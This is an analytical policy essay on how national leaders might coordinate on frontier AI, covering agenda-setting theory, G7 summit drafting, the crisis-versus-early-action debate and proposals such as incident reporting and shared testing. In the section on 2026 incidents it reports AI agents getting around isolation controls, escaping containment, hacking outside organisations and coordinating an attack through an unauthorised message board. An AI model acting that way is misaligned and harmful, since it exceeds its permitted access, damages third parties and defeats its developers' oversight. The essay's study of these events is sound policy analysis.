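# Getting National Leaders to Coordinate on AI Before a Crisis: Proposals, Forums and Influence

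## How an issue reaches a national leader

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means governments agreeing to act together, or in similar ways, on AI systems whose effects cross borders. National leaders (presidents and prime ministers, not the ministers and officials under them) have endorsed texts on AI since at least 2018, first at a G7 meeting and later at a series of summits devoted to AI. Some researchers, companies, think tanks and governments now want leaders to go further before a disaster forces them to.

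Most of these proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A coordination measure is anything several governments agree to do together or alike. Some measures ask little of governments, such as sharing reports of accidents. Red lines, which are AI uses or behaviours that governments agree never to allow, are more demanding. So are capability thresholds, which are defined levels of AI ability that trigger an agreed response. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing some AI development so that safety work and institutions can keep up, is more demanding still. The more a measure demands of the parties, the more it depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement.

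### Why frontier AI is a problem between countries

A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier models, but people nearly everywhere can use them or be harmed by their misuse. Someone with access to a capable model may use it to attack another country's computer networks or to get help with a biological weapon. A model may also escape its developers' control and do damage on machines far from where they built it. Leaders have begun to describe these dangers themselves, writing in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) of capable systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. The President of the Republic of Finland published this statement (the September Call) on 21 September.

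Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives an economic reason why nobody takes charge of such risks unprompted. Whoever slows development or pays for emergency capacity bears the cost, but everyone benefits, so each party does better by waiting for others to pay. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experimental games modelled on climate change, players pay into a common fund to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they don't know where the threshold is or what crossing it would do, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Mengesha is mainly concerned with AI companies, infrastructure operators and regulators. The reasoning seems to apply to states too, probably more strongly, because a government can make a company pay its share but no comparable authority can make governments pay theirs.

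### What leaders can do, and what they lack

Ministries and regulators settle most international business without involving a leader, and they could settle a good part of AI policy too. But a minister can usually commit only one ministry. A serious agreement on frontier AI might bind the trade ministry (over chip exports), the defence ministry, the industry ministry and the intelligence services at once, and someone has to overrule any that object. A leader can also make concessions on AI in return for concessions on tariffs or a war, which no AI official has the authority to do, and can put a question directly to a rival leader.

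Leaders can sometimes settle in direct talks what their negotiators could not settle in drafting. The G7 is a group of seven industrial democracies (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada), and the European Union also takes part. In *The value of the G7*, Boehm (2019) recalls the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, where he was the Canadian prime minister's chief negotiator. The American side questioned the point of supporting the "international rules-based order", and the dispute nearly prevented agreement on the communiqué, the joint text that leaders issue at the end. An impromptu discussion among the leaders saved it. Chatham House's *It's time to rethink the G7* (2025) lists settling members' internal disputes as one of the group's four purposes. Leaders can also undo an agreement, as President Trump showed when he turned against the consensus on Twitter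 after the Charlevoix documents were released.

Far more problems call for a decision than national leaders have time to consider. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats this as the basic constraint on any government. A summit gives each subject perhaps an hour, and not every leader stays for it. Trump left the 2025 G7 summit at Kananaskis early. Chatham House noted that he missed a discussion with Ukraine's president and the only session with invited leaders from countries such as India and Brazil.

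Leaders also lack technical knowledge, and many have little wish to acquire it. Kirton, in *The Significance of the Seven-Power Summit*, a study of the 1980s summits, observed that elected heads of government were much more comfortable talking politics than discussing exchange-rate zones. A rule about which test results should halt the training of an AI model is at least as daunting. So leaders hand the detail to specialists, who cannot make large bargains themselves. The Global Summitry Project (2021) found that at the G20, the larger group that includes China and India, big bargains among leaders had increasingly given way to small technical ones, in routine communiqués written by experts.

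### Kingdon's account: problems, remedies and politics

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get decision-makers' attention and others do not. The best-known account comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on close observation of Washington. Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which people begin with a solution and look for a problem it fits about as often as they do the reverse.

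In Kingdon's version, three streams of activity run side by side, each largely on its own schedule. In the problem stream, people come to think government should fix some condition, because of a disaster, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists develop remedies, often for years and without a crisis in view. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. A subject gets onto the agenda when a recognised problem, a ready remedy and favourable politics meet, and Kingdon called the short period in which they can meet a policy window. Usually a policy entrepreneur has to bring them together. This is a person or group that invests time, money and reputation in getting a particular remedy adopted. Some, such as lobbyists, work in public, while others are analysts or academics few voters have heard of.

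Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that policymakers' attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out options, so a solution may have to be ready before policymakers turn to the issue. They add that many windows of opportunity open, but most close before anyone uses them. The solution must also be acceptable to officials. Specialists narrow down proposals by asking whether they would work, what they would cost and whether they fit prevailing values. Officials may pass over an idea that fails any of these tests, even when the timing is right.

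Getting an issue onto the agenda also doesn't guarantee that a policy will be adopted. Signé reviews later research that splits Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which a problem and a remedy come together, and a decision window, in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt the result. In Øvald's revision of this idea, the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, which skilled coalition builders then have to turn into policy. Much of what leaders sign at summits looks like this kind of commitment.

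Kingdon's framework is easy to apply after the fact and hard to test. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, and judged that only 334 applied it. They also repeat an older complaint that its users share a vocabulary but not definitions. Kingdon was explaining American domestic politics. Scholars have since tried the framework on the European Union and international organisations, but a summit of rival states is very different from Congress. The framework is more useful for checking whether there is a recognised problem, a finished remedy and a willing government than for forecasting what will happen.

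### Birkland's account: when a shock changes the agenda

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that draws attention to a problem. Kingdon coined the term but defined it loosely, and Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, made it precise enough to measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) defines such an event as sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that such harm could happen in the future. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance whether one will have any effect.

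Many crises do not change policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings in the United States repeatedly draw attention and seldom change the law, partly because the subject is bitterly contested and each side promotes its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to create opportunities for policy change until experience of the same problem had built up. An event's effect also depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it. In their view, COVID-19 did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, despite its scale, because it unfolded slowly and experts had expected something like it.

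Officials once paid very little attention to AI's harms. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 AI strategy documents that the US federal government issued or collected between 2016 and 2020, coding more than 4,100 paragraphs by hand. Schiff separated "traditional" focusing events, such as technical advances, military rivalry and adoption by industry, from "transformative" ones, which were protests, scandals and disasters. Forty documents contained at least one traditional event, and only ten contained a transformative one. Nearly 96% of all the focusing events Schiff recorded were traditional.

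So officials did notice events, but they almost entirely passed over those in which AI had hurt someone, such as wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars, even though 57 of the 63 documents discussed the ethics of AI. The study is limited because Schiff was the only coder, used a looser definition of an event than Birkland's, and worked mostly with papers from the executive branch. Schiff acknowledges that scandals may have influenced legislators without affecting agency strategies.

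Harm and near misses have since moved to the front of the argument. On 16 September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and its allies wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to demand binding safety standards, basing their case on that summer's AI security incidents. The September Call, an appeal by leaders, followed five days later. The comparison with Schiff's documents is loose, because an advocacy letter and an appeal by leaders differ from an agency's strategy paper.

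It is less clear whether AI incidents work as focusing events in Birkland's sense. They can be sudden, and a near miss counts. But the harm often has no single location, and outsiders may learn of it only when a company chooses to tell them. ARI and its co-signatories complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A run of incidents over several months looks more like the slow build-up of evidence in public health. Such a build-up can still focus attention. DeLeo and colleagues note that cases in the 2009 swine flu and 2014 Ebola outbreaks mounted so fast that they had much the same effect as a sudden shock.

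### How a sentence gets into a summit text

The G7 route is the best described, because several people who worked on the group's texts, or studied them closely, have written about it. The G7 has no charter or secretariat, and its members decide everything by consensus rather than by vote.

An idea usually begins outside government, in a letter, statement, report or proposal meant to put a problem or a remedy before decision-makers. Think tanks, businesses, unions and civil society each have a recognised group that contributes ideas to the G7 during the year. The host chooses the year's themes, so the idea then has to interest an adviser to the host leader or a ministry with a stake in the subject. It has a better chance if it fits a theme the host already has. AI got into the Charlevoix summit largely as a question about jobs. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had made the future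 of work a priority, so labour and innovation ministers held a joint session on AI and employment in March 2018. Boehm says the leaders' text on AI, the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence, grew out of that preparation.

The sentence then goes to the sherpas, the officials who negotiate a summit's text on their leaders' behalf. *The Group of Eight and the European Union*, a 1998 account, describes each sherpa preparing for a year with two deputies, one from the foreign ministry and one from the finance ministry. Specialists work under them in negotiating groups, of which there were some 34 during France's presidency in 2019.

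Kirton describes how sherpas prepared for summits in the 1980s. In the autumn they compared their leaders' priorities and political limits. They discussed the agenda at a second meeting in early winter, and about two months later they discussed what the text might say. In the last month they argued over exact wording. On the final night of the summit they worked until morning, put square brackets around whatever they could not agree on, and left the bracketed text for the leaders to settle. On this account, a leader personally decides only a few phrases. One exception was Biarritz in 2019, where Emmanuel Macron, a former sherpa himself, began from a blank page and drafted the declaration with the other leaders in the closing session, as Agence Europe's *A final declaration developed in an innovative way* reported.

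The G7 is moving away from the long communiqué. Before the Charlevoix summit, Canada negotiated seven separate agreements, including one on AI, so that they would survive if the main text collapsed. Boehm later told Policy Magazine's *Policy Q&A* that the sherpas settled those seven first, subject to the leaders' approval, and left the communiqué until last. He said in a *Policy Q&A* interview (Van Dusen 2026) that by the 2026 summit at Évian, the G7 had almost entirely replaced the single communiqué with short declarations on particular subjects. This probably helps a proposal on AI, since a dispute over Iran or climate no longer has to block the AI text as well.

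### Where proposals drop out

Most issues presumably fail at the start, when a host with room for only a handful of themes picks others, and these failures go unrecorded. The failures that negotiators remember come later, and several happened inside a single government. At the Charlevoix summit, most of the G7 backed a charter on plastic waste in the oceans. The United States stayed out partly because its own agencies disagreed, and Japan stayed out because it had not had time to consult its industry about targets. Other leaders could not have resolved either problem by arguing for the charter at the summit. There was further trouble at the same summit because the American negotiating team lacked high-level approval for parts of the text.

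The need for consensus removes more content, because one unwilling member can block what the rest have agreed, as the United States did on climate change in 2017 and 2018. The threat of a veto can also leave a sentence in place but make it vague. Kirton noticed that precise national commitments tended to end up in an appendix.

Once a text gets through, officials still have to carry it out, and leaders' interest doesn't predict whether they will. Van Dusen quotes Boehm as saying that much of the preparatory work for Évian, including work on AI safeguards, would not interest the American president, although US officials had attended all the preparatory meetings. Officials can also revive a proposal that leaders have left half-finished. Three months after Charlevoix, ministers for the environment, energy and fisheries met in Halifax, extended the plastics charter to other countries and brought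 in large companies. The meetings raised $200 million for cleaning up plastic, protecting coastal communities and related work.

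## Deciding whether to act before a crisis or prepare for one

People who want leaders to coordinate on frontier AI disagree about timing. Some want agreements now, while the damage is still small. Others think leaders will refuse serious limits until something goes badly wrong, and that the useful work today is preparing treaties, institutions and contacts for that moment. The disagreement matters because a campaign has limited money and few chances to speak to a leader.

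### The argument for preparing

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, March 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues for preparing for a crisis. It starts from the claim that governments are currently almost unable to agree on binding limits for frontier AI.

They give several reasons. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so an international agreement offers it little. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Middle powers, states with diplomatic weight but without the AI industries of the United States or China, worry more about losing access to the technology than about controlling it. The United Nations generally cannot override its members, and its consensus negotiations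 tend towards whatever the least willing member will accept. Companies control the models and most of the evidence about what the models can do. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that in a crisis leaders have to decide quickly, measures become harder to veto, and doing nothing starts to look worse than cooperating. They don't assume that leaders become any wiser, and they expect the policy window to be short because the old interests soon recover. They also argue that crises mostly speed up existing procedures and rarely create new ones. If so, what a government can do in that window depends largely on what it has already prepared, so preparation should begin now. They call this approach "explicitly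 second-best" to an agreement that states and companies reach before a crisis.

Much of the preparation is drafting treaties in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues want them written in modules, so that negotiators can pick the parts that fit the crisis. They cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the international ozone treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments wanted it, and agreement then came relatively fast. Wilkinson and colleagues would also give national AI safety institutes formal duties in an emergency. Governments would define in advance the conditions that activate emergency powers, and courts could check their use. Rival governments would maintain back-channels like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, and developers would build in ways to shut their systems down.

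### What the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 add

Wilkinson and colleagues use the financial crisis of 2007–08 as their example of a crisis that led to lasting rules. It wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value, and central banks and finance ministries responded with emergency lending, guarantees and bailouts. New capital rules for banks followed, along with the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this result to four conditions: all the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the trouble spread, the institutions that took charge already existed, and they had enough authority to bypass the usual vetoes. Poorer countries were absent from the talks, so they had little say over rules that then applied to them.

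In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost around $8 billion globally, and Britain's National Health Service had to cancel appointments and procedures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but other organisations trusted its technical staff, and experts handled much of the response through informal contacts. An independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Britain later centralised its response to cyber crises. The attack also helped states clarify that hospitals should be off limits, but it led to little other international governance. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

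COVID-19 shows that even a large and urgent crisis can leave few lasting arrangements for handling the next threat that crosses borders. Estimates of excess deaths from the pandemic range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization had no means of enforcement, and member states had already weakened it. Even the later Pandemic Agreement leaves critical commitments non-binding, including those on fair access to vaccines.

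Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce durable rules when nobody can deny what happened, the harm falls about equally on all the major powers, people already trust the experts in that field, and a body already exists to coordinate a response. By these criteria, many AI crises would resemble COVID-19 more than the banking crash. An accident will usually begin with one company's system in one country, so other governments will have someone to blame, and the company will hold most of the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that a crisis doesn't guarantee durable rules, and point to climate change as another danger that has produced only inadequate commitments.

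The cases also can't support the whole argument, because in all of them a crisis had already happened. Comparing them may show why one response worked better than another, but it can't show how often governments reach agreement without a crisis.

The remedy also has a difficulty, which is that it requires a fair part of the agreement that Wilkinson and colleagues think is out of reach. For a draft treaty to be usable, they want states to settle its main obligations and wording beforehand, and its enforcement in general terms. They answer that a draft commits nobody, so officials can explore positions informally and leave the most contentious points until later. That seems plausible among friendly governments, but less so between Washington and Beijing, because each side would be showing the other what it might concede.

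### The argument for acting first

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) made the opposite case in July 2026, as governments gathered in Geneva for the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist in Britain, had both worked with the UN's advisory body on AI. They argue that guardrails almost always cost less before a disaster than repairs do afterwards, and that if the world waits for the first AI crisis to build serious institutions, it will already have failed. They present this as the lesson of past technological revolutions but give no figures.

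Chesterman and Hall want an international AI agency that would maintain shared evidence about risks, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments that can't evaluate frontier models themselves. It would not license every model. To work around the rivalry between the United States and China, they propose that a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and responsible companies begin the work, with countries such as Britain, India, Japan and Singapore building momentum. The two great powers would be essential only in the long run.

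This is a reasonable answer to the problem of vetoes for evidence and standards. A coalition can collect incident reports without US permission, but it can't easily limit what frontier companies build, since most of them answer to one of the two governments outside the coalition. The deadlock doesn't block most of the agency's proposed tasks, so Chesterman and Hall and Wilkinson and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest.

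A more serious objection to waiting is that the first crisis might be irreversible. Governments learned from the banking crash because they and the banks survived it, but they may not survive an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of an attack in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has also argued that "we may not have many future chances" to get AI governance right. Neither remark shows that an irreversible crisis is likely. But plans for acting after a crisis are useless if nobody can carry them out afterwards, so anyone who assigns such a crisis even a modest probability has a strong reason to want some limits in place first.

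Supporters of early action treat the risk of rules made in a panic as a reason not to wait for a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues share this worry, warning that governance after a crisis nobody prepared for may be badly designed and prone to failure, but they treat it as a reason to prepare. Their account of the banking crash is a partial example, in which officials moved fast and a large part of the world had rules imposed on it.

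Early rules can also be bad. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's book, gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which on a literal reading threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. Chesterman also thinks the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001. David Collingridge described the general problem in his 1980 work on the control of technology. Acting early is easy, but nobody yet knows what the harms will be, and by the time people know much more, changing course is much harder. This counts against detailed early rules about AI, but much less against early institutions that can revise their rules as they learn.

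### Whether governance has to follow disaster

In the same review Chesterman writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons came largely from their use in the trenches. Chesterman had just told readers of the *Straits Times*, however, that the world can't wait for a crisis.

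The two positions are compatible up to a point, because one concerns what governments should do and the other what they usually do. But a new international agency looks very much like a major change in the institutions of global order. If such changes require a crisis, campaigning for the agency in calm times mostly serves to have plans ready, and Chesterman's position would then be close to that of Wilkinson and colleagues. One possible reply is that the agency would begin modestly, as a coalition without a universal treaty, which might not count as major change. The link between a disaster and the institution that follows it can also be loose. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

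Chesterman makes an exception for the Montreal Protocol, arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on the chemicals. Two months later British scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century.

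So governments agreed on the framework before the shock of the ozone hole and on binding cuts after it. The hole harmed hardly anyone directly, and scientists were still arguing about its cause when governments agreed to the cuts, but it suddenly revealed that serious harm was possible, which is enough for a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The ozone agreements therefore show that governments can accept binding limits without a catastrophe, but not that they can do so without a scare. The agreements were also easier to reach because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could expect to sell substitutes, whereas a company that slows down its best AI model has nothing comparable to sell instead.

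The Nuclear Security Summits are a clearer example of leaders acting before a crisis. Barack Obama invited leaders to Washington in April 2010 to discuss keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, and 47 countries took part. More summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. No terrorist had ever exploded a nuclear weapon. The attacks of September 2001 had made nuclear terrorism easier to imagine, but they happened almost nine years before the first summit and did not involve nuclear material. Several countries, including Ukraine, gave up their highly enriched uranium during these years. Leaders also used the meetings to press for ratification of a 2005 treaty amendment on protecting nuclear material, which took effect in 2016.

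The Nuclear Security Summits show that presidents and prime ministers can coordinate before a disaster, but it is less clear how far this applies to frontier AI. Most of the promises were voluntary, and each country chose its own. The summits dealt mainly with civilian material and left military stocks, by far the larger share, almost untouched. Guarding uranium badly gave no country an advantage over its rivals, so governments could improve security without losing much ground to one another. Even so, Russia stayed away from the final summit. The summits are a better precedent for agreements to share incident reports or protect model weights from theft, and offer much less support for the hope that leaders will limit their own countries' most capable models before a disaster.

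A scare, or one leader willing to use political capital, can thus replace a disaster when the main parties have to give up little. Neither case shows rivals accepting a major limit on themselves in calm conditions. On that point, the historical record seems to support Wilkinson and colleagues, although a crisis doesn't reliably lead rivals to accept such limits either.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 were the crisis

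In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. On 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explained that the models had got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. After a total of six days at OpenAI, they described AI agents coordinating an attack over several days through an unauthorised message board.

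Other companies made similar disclosures. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three outside organisations. Meta disclosed a case in August. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after a newspaper asked.

AI security experts had expected that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). The first official reaction in Washington was cautious. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). Members of both American parties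 later criticised the administration for doing too little, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*.

On 24 September, after a phone call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics on 18 June. He complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it. The government said that no personal information was involved. Knox (2026), in *Newly uncovered OpenAI attacks put more pressure on global leaders to act*, presented the revelation as pressure on leaders generally. Several leaders had issued the September Call three days earlier.

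Legislators and courts were busier than heads of government. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing, compulsory disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. Two members introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Altman declined to attend a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause, while senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. By late October, Dempsey was describing a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" of lawsuits and investigations in *AI security incidents accelerate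 global regulatory response*, much of it based on existing laws.

The incidents therefore got AI safety onto the agenda, but they probably don't amount to the crisis that Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind. The damage was small and fell unevenly. Critics also disagreed about what had happened, with some blaming ordinary security lapses at the companies and others seeing machines slipping out of human control. Kahn and Forlini noted that an admission of this kind is also a boast about how capable the product is. Only one of the four features was clearly present, the authority that technical experts already have in cybersecurity. The senators' argument about China suggests that the old veto had survived largely intact.

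Australians heard about the June intrusion only in late September, so the news also didn't arrive as a single shock. Any effect is more likely to come from the build-up of incidents. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack might not prompt regulation by itself but came on top of several other alarms.

The earlier alarm that mattered most in Washington came from a model's capabilities rather than an accident. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that it worried national security officials and financial regulators. Kahn and Forlini date the shift in American policy to that announcement. In early June President Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. The order stated that it was not a basis for mandatory licensing, yet the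 same week the government temporarily put export controls on two Anthropic models, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. A demonstration of what a model can do had moved a reluctant government before any disaster. This is some evidence against the view that only crises prompt action, and it suggests an approach for people who want early action, since evaluators can produce such demonstrations on purpose.

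### Preparations that serve both strategies

Some measures are worth having whichever view of timing is right. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) offers a method for finding them. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Influenza topped the British government's list of pandemic risks from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans didn't allow for a disease spread by people without symptoms, as COVID-19 was. A treaty drafted for one kind of AI crisis could likewise fail to address the one that occurs.

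The alternative is to ask which capabilities would help in many crises, without guessing which one will come. The team collected just under 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. To keep the scenarios varied, they chose three yes-or-no features for each class, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. They listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target. For example, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off a model already in use.

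Raters then judge each capability against each scenario. They decide whether it applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects on scales of one to three. A government can then choose a decision rule that suits its priorities, apply it to the finished grid, and see the share of scenarios in which each capability passes.

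| Decision rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | it is applicable, helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | it changes the course of the crisis and has no severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and has no realistic substitute |
| Worst-case | it meets the load-bearing test and the scenario threatens human survival |

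In the pilot, two coordination capabilities, mobilising the responsible institutions and joint action between countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government could start on coordination before settling how much risk it will accept. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because coordination helps in a wide range of crises but seldom ends one. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in just 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model passed in 32%, the highest share.

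This evidence is thin. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, no more than twice each, did so themselves instead of using a panel of experts, and say the ranking is tentative. Their judgments about improvisation may matter more to the choice between acting and preparing. Mengesha and colleagues judged that governments could use existing institutions to improvise a fair amount of the response to cyber and biological attacks, but much less of the response to a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable at once, so a government that had built most of them might still fail. If these judgments hold up, the crises that leave the least room for learning afterwards also require the most preparation.

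Mengesha and colleagues recommend that each government name a lead institution for every class of crisis and check which working relationships it already has with AI companies and allied regulators. These steps would take few resources. In support, they cite Wilkinson and colleagues as showing that response networks formed during past crises. That fits WannaCry better than the banking crash, where Wilkinson and colleagues give most of the credit to existing institutions. The advice is sound in either case, because nobody should count on building a network in the middle of an emergency.

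A channel for reporting incidents would also suit both camps. If one had existed between OpenAI and the Australian government, Albanese might have known of the June intrusion well before September, whether or not a crisis followed. Stronger safety institutes would suit both camps too. Chesterman and Hall would build their agency on the existing international network of AI institutes, and Wilkinson and colleagues would base crisis-response teams in it.

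The two strategies differ on when to ask leaders to limit what companies may build. Someone who thinks the first serious crisis will be survivable can leave those limits in a draft and concentrate on preparing, but someone who doubts it has to ask for them now and expect several refusals. Preparing could give leaders an excuse to put off the harder decision about limits. Both strategies need the limits drafted, though, because negotiators will need the same text after an accident if leaders reject it this year.

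## Choosing what to ask leaders to agree

A campaign has to decide what the text should oblige a state to do, whether it wants an agreement now or a draft ready for a crisis. The measures below run roughly from least to most demanding. The order is approximate because a strict version of a mild measure can demand more of a state than a weak version of a severe one. For example, many governments would find a duty to report every AI intrusion within a day harder to accept than a red line if nobody checks compliance with it.

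### Incident reports and hotlines

Under an incident-reporting agreement, companies tell their own government when an AI model causes harm or nearly does, and governments pass on what others need to know. Mengesha finds two useful precedents in older fields. The International Health Regulations, a treaty on disease outbreaks, require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a standard scale for nuclear accidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about how serious an event is while they are dealing with it.

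Governments would need a similar deadline and scale for AI, and the scale would be hard to write. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Nobody has obviously been hurt, and it is unclear how alarmed anyone should be.

A hotline is simpler. Each government names an official whom the others can reach at any hour, and agrees on how that official gets a leader on the line. Diplomats have a partial template in cyber security. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of meeting summaries from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, records that governments discussed a directory of contact points in New York in July 2026. The United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents that September.

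Neither measure costs much money. A leader mainly has to decide whether to make companies report, and whether to show foreign governments reports that could reveal weaknesses in the country's own systems. Both measures have broad support. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, told a session in New Delhi that transparency and incident reporting were the most critical infrastructure to build. He suggested that governments next share information on failures and near misses, which might lead to an international centre for responding to AI incidents.

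The weakness is that companies may report only what makes them look good. Cormann noted that 25 organisations in nine countries had filed reports under a voluntary code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. But those reports describe how a company manages risk, which is very different from admitting that a model broke into someone's network. A company that reports such an incident promptly also takes blame that a rival could avoid by staying silent.

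Aviation has a partial answer in a confidential system, run by NASA, where American pilots can report near misses. A prompt report usually protects them from a penalty for an honest mistake. An AI agreement could do the same by keeping early reports confidential and punishing late disclosure more heavily than the incident itself. This would work less well for an incident that has already harmed people in another country, because their government will want to know who was responsible.

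### Tests that other countries accept

A common testing standard specifies which dangerous abilities testers look for, which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets and what counts as a pass. Under mutual recognition, countries also accept each other's results, so a company doesn't have to repeat the test in each one. This gives companies something they want, which few of the other measures do.

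Governments would have to pay for skilled testers and secure facilities, and leaders would have to accept a foreign institute's result instead of one from their own country. Singapore is among the main advocates of this approach. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the New Delhi session that governments need interoperable standards and better practical tools for testing. She compared the work to deciding how far other aircraft must stay behind an Airbus A380, whose wake can destabilize them. Singapore needed extensive research and trials to find the safe distance, and turning the science into a rule took a long time.

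Aviation also shows how mutual recognition breaks down. For decades, regulators around the world largely relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify American aircraft. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China and then the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did. European regulators also did their own review before letting it fly again. A government might likewise be too lenient with its own AI company, and every country that recognises that government's tests would repeat the mistake.

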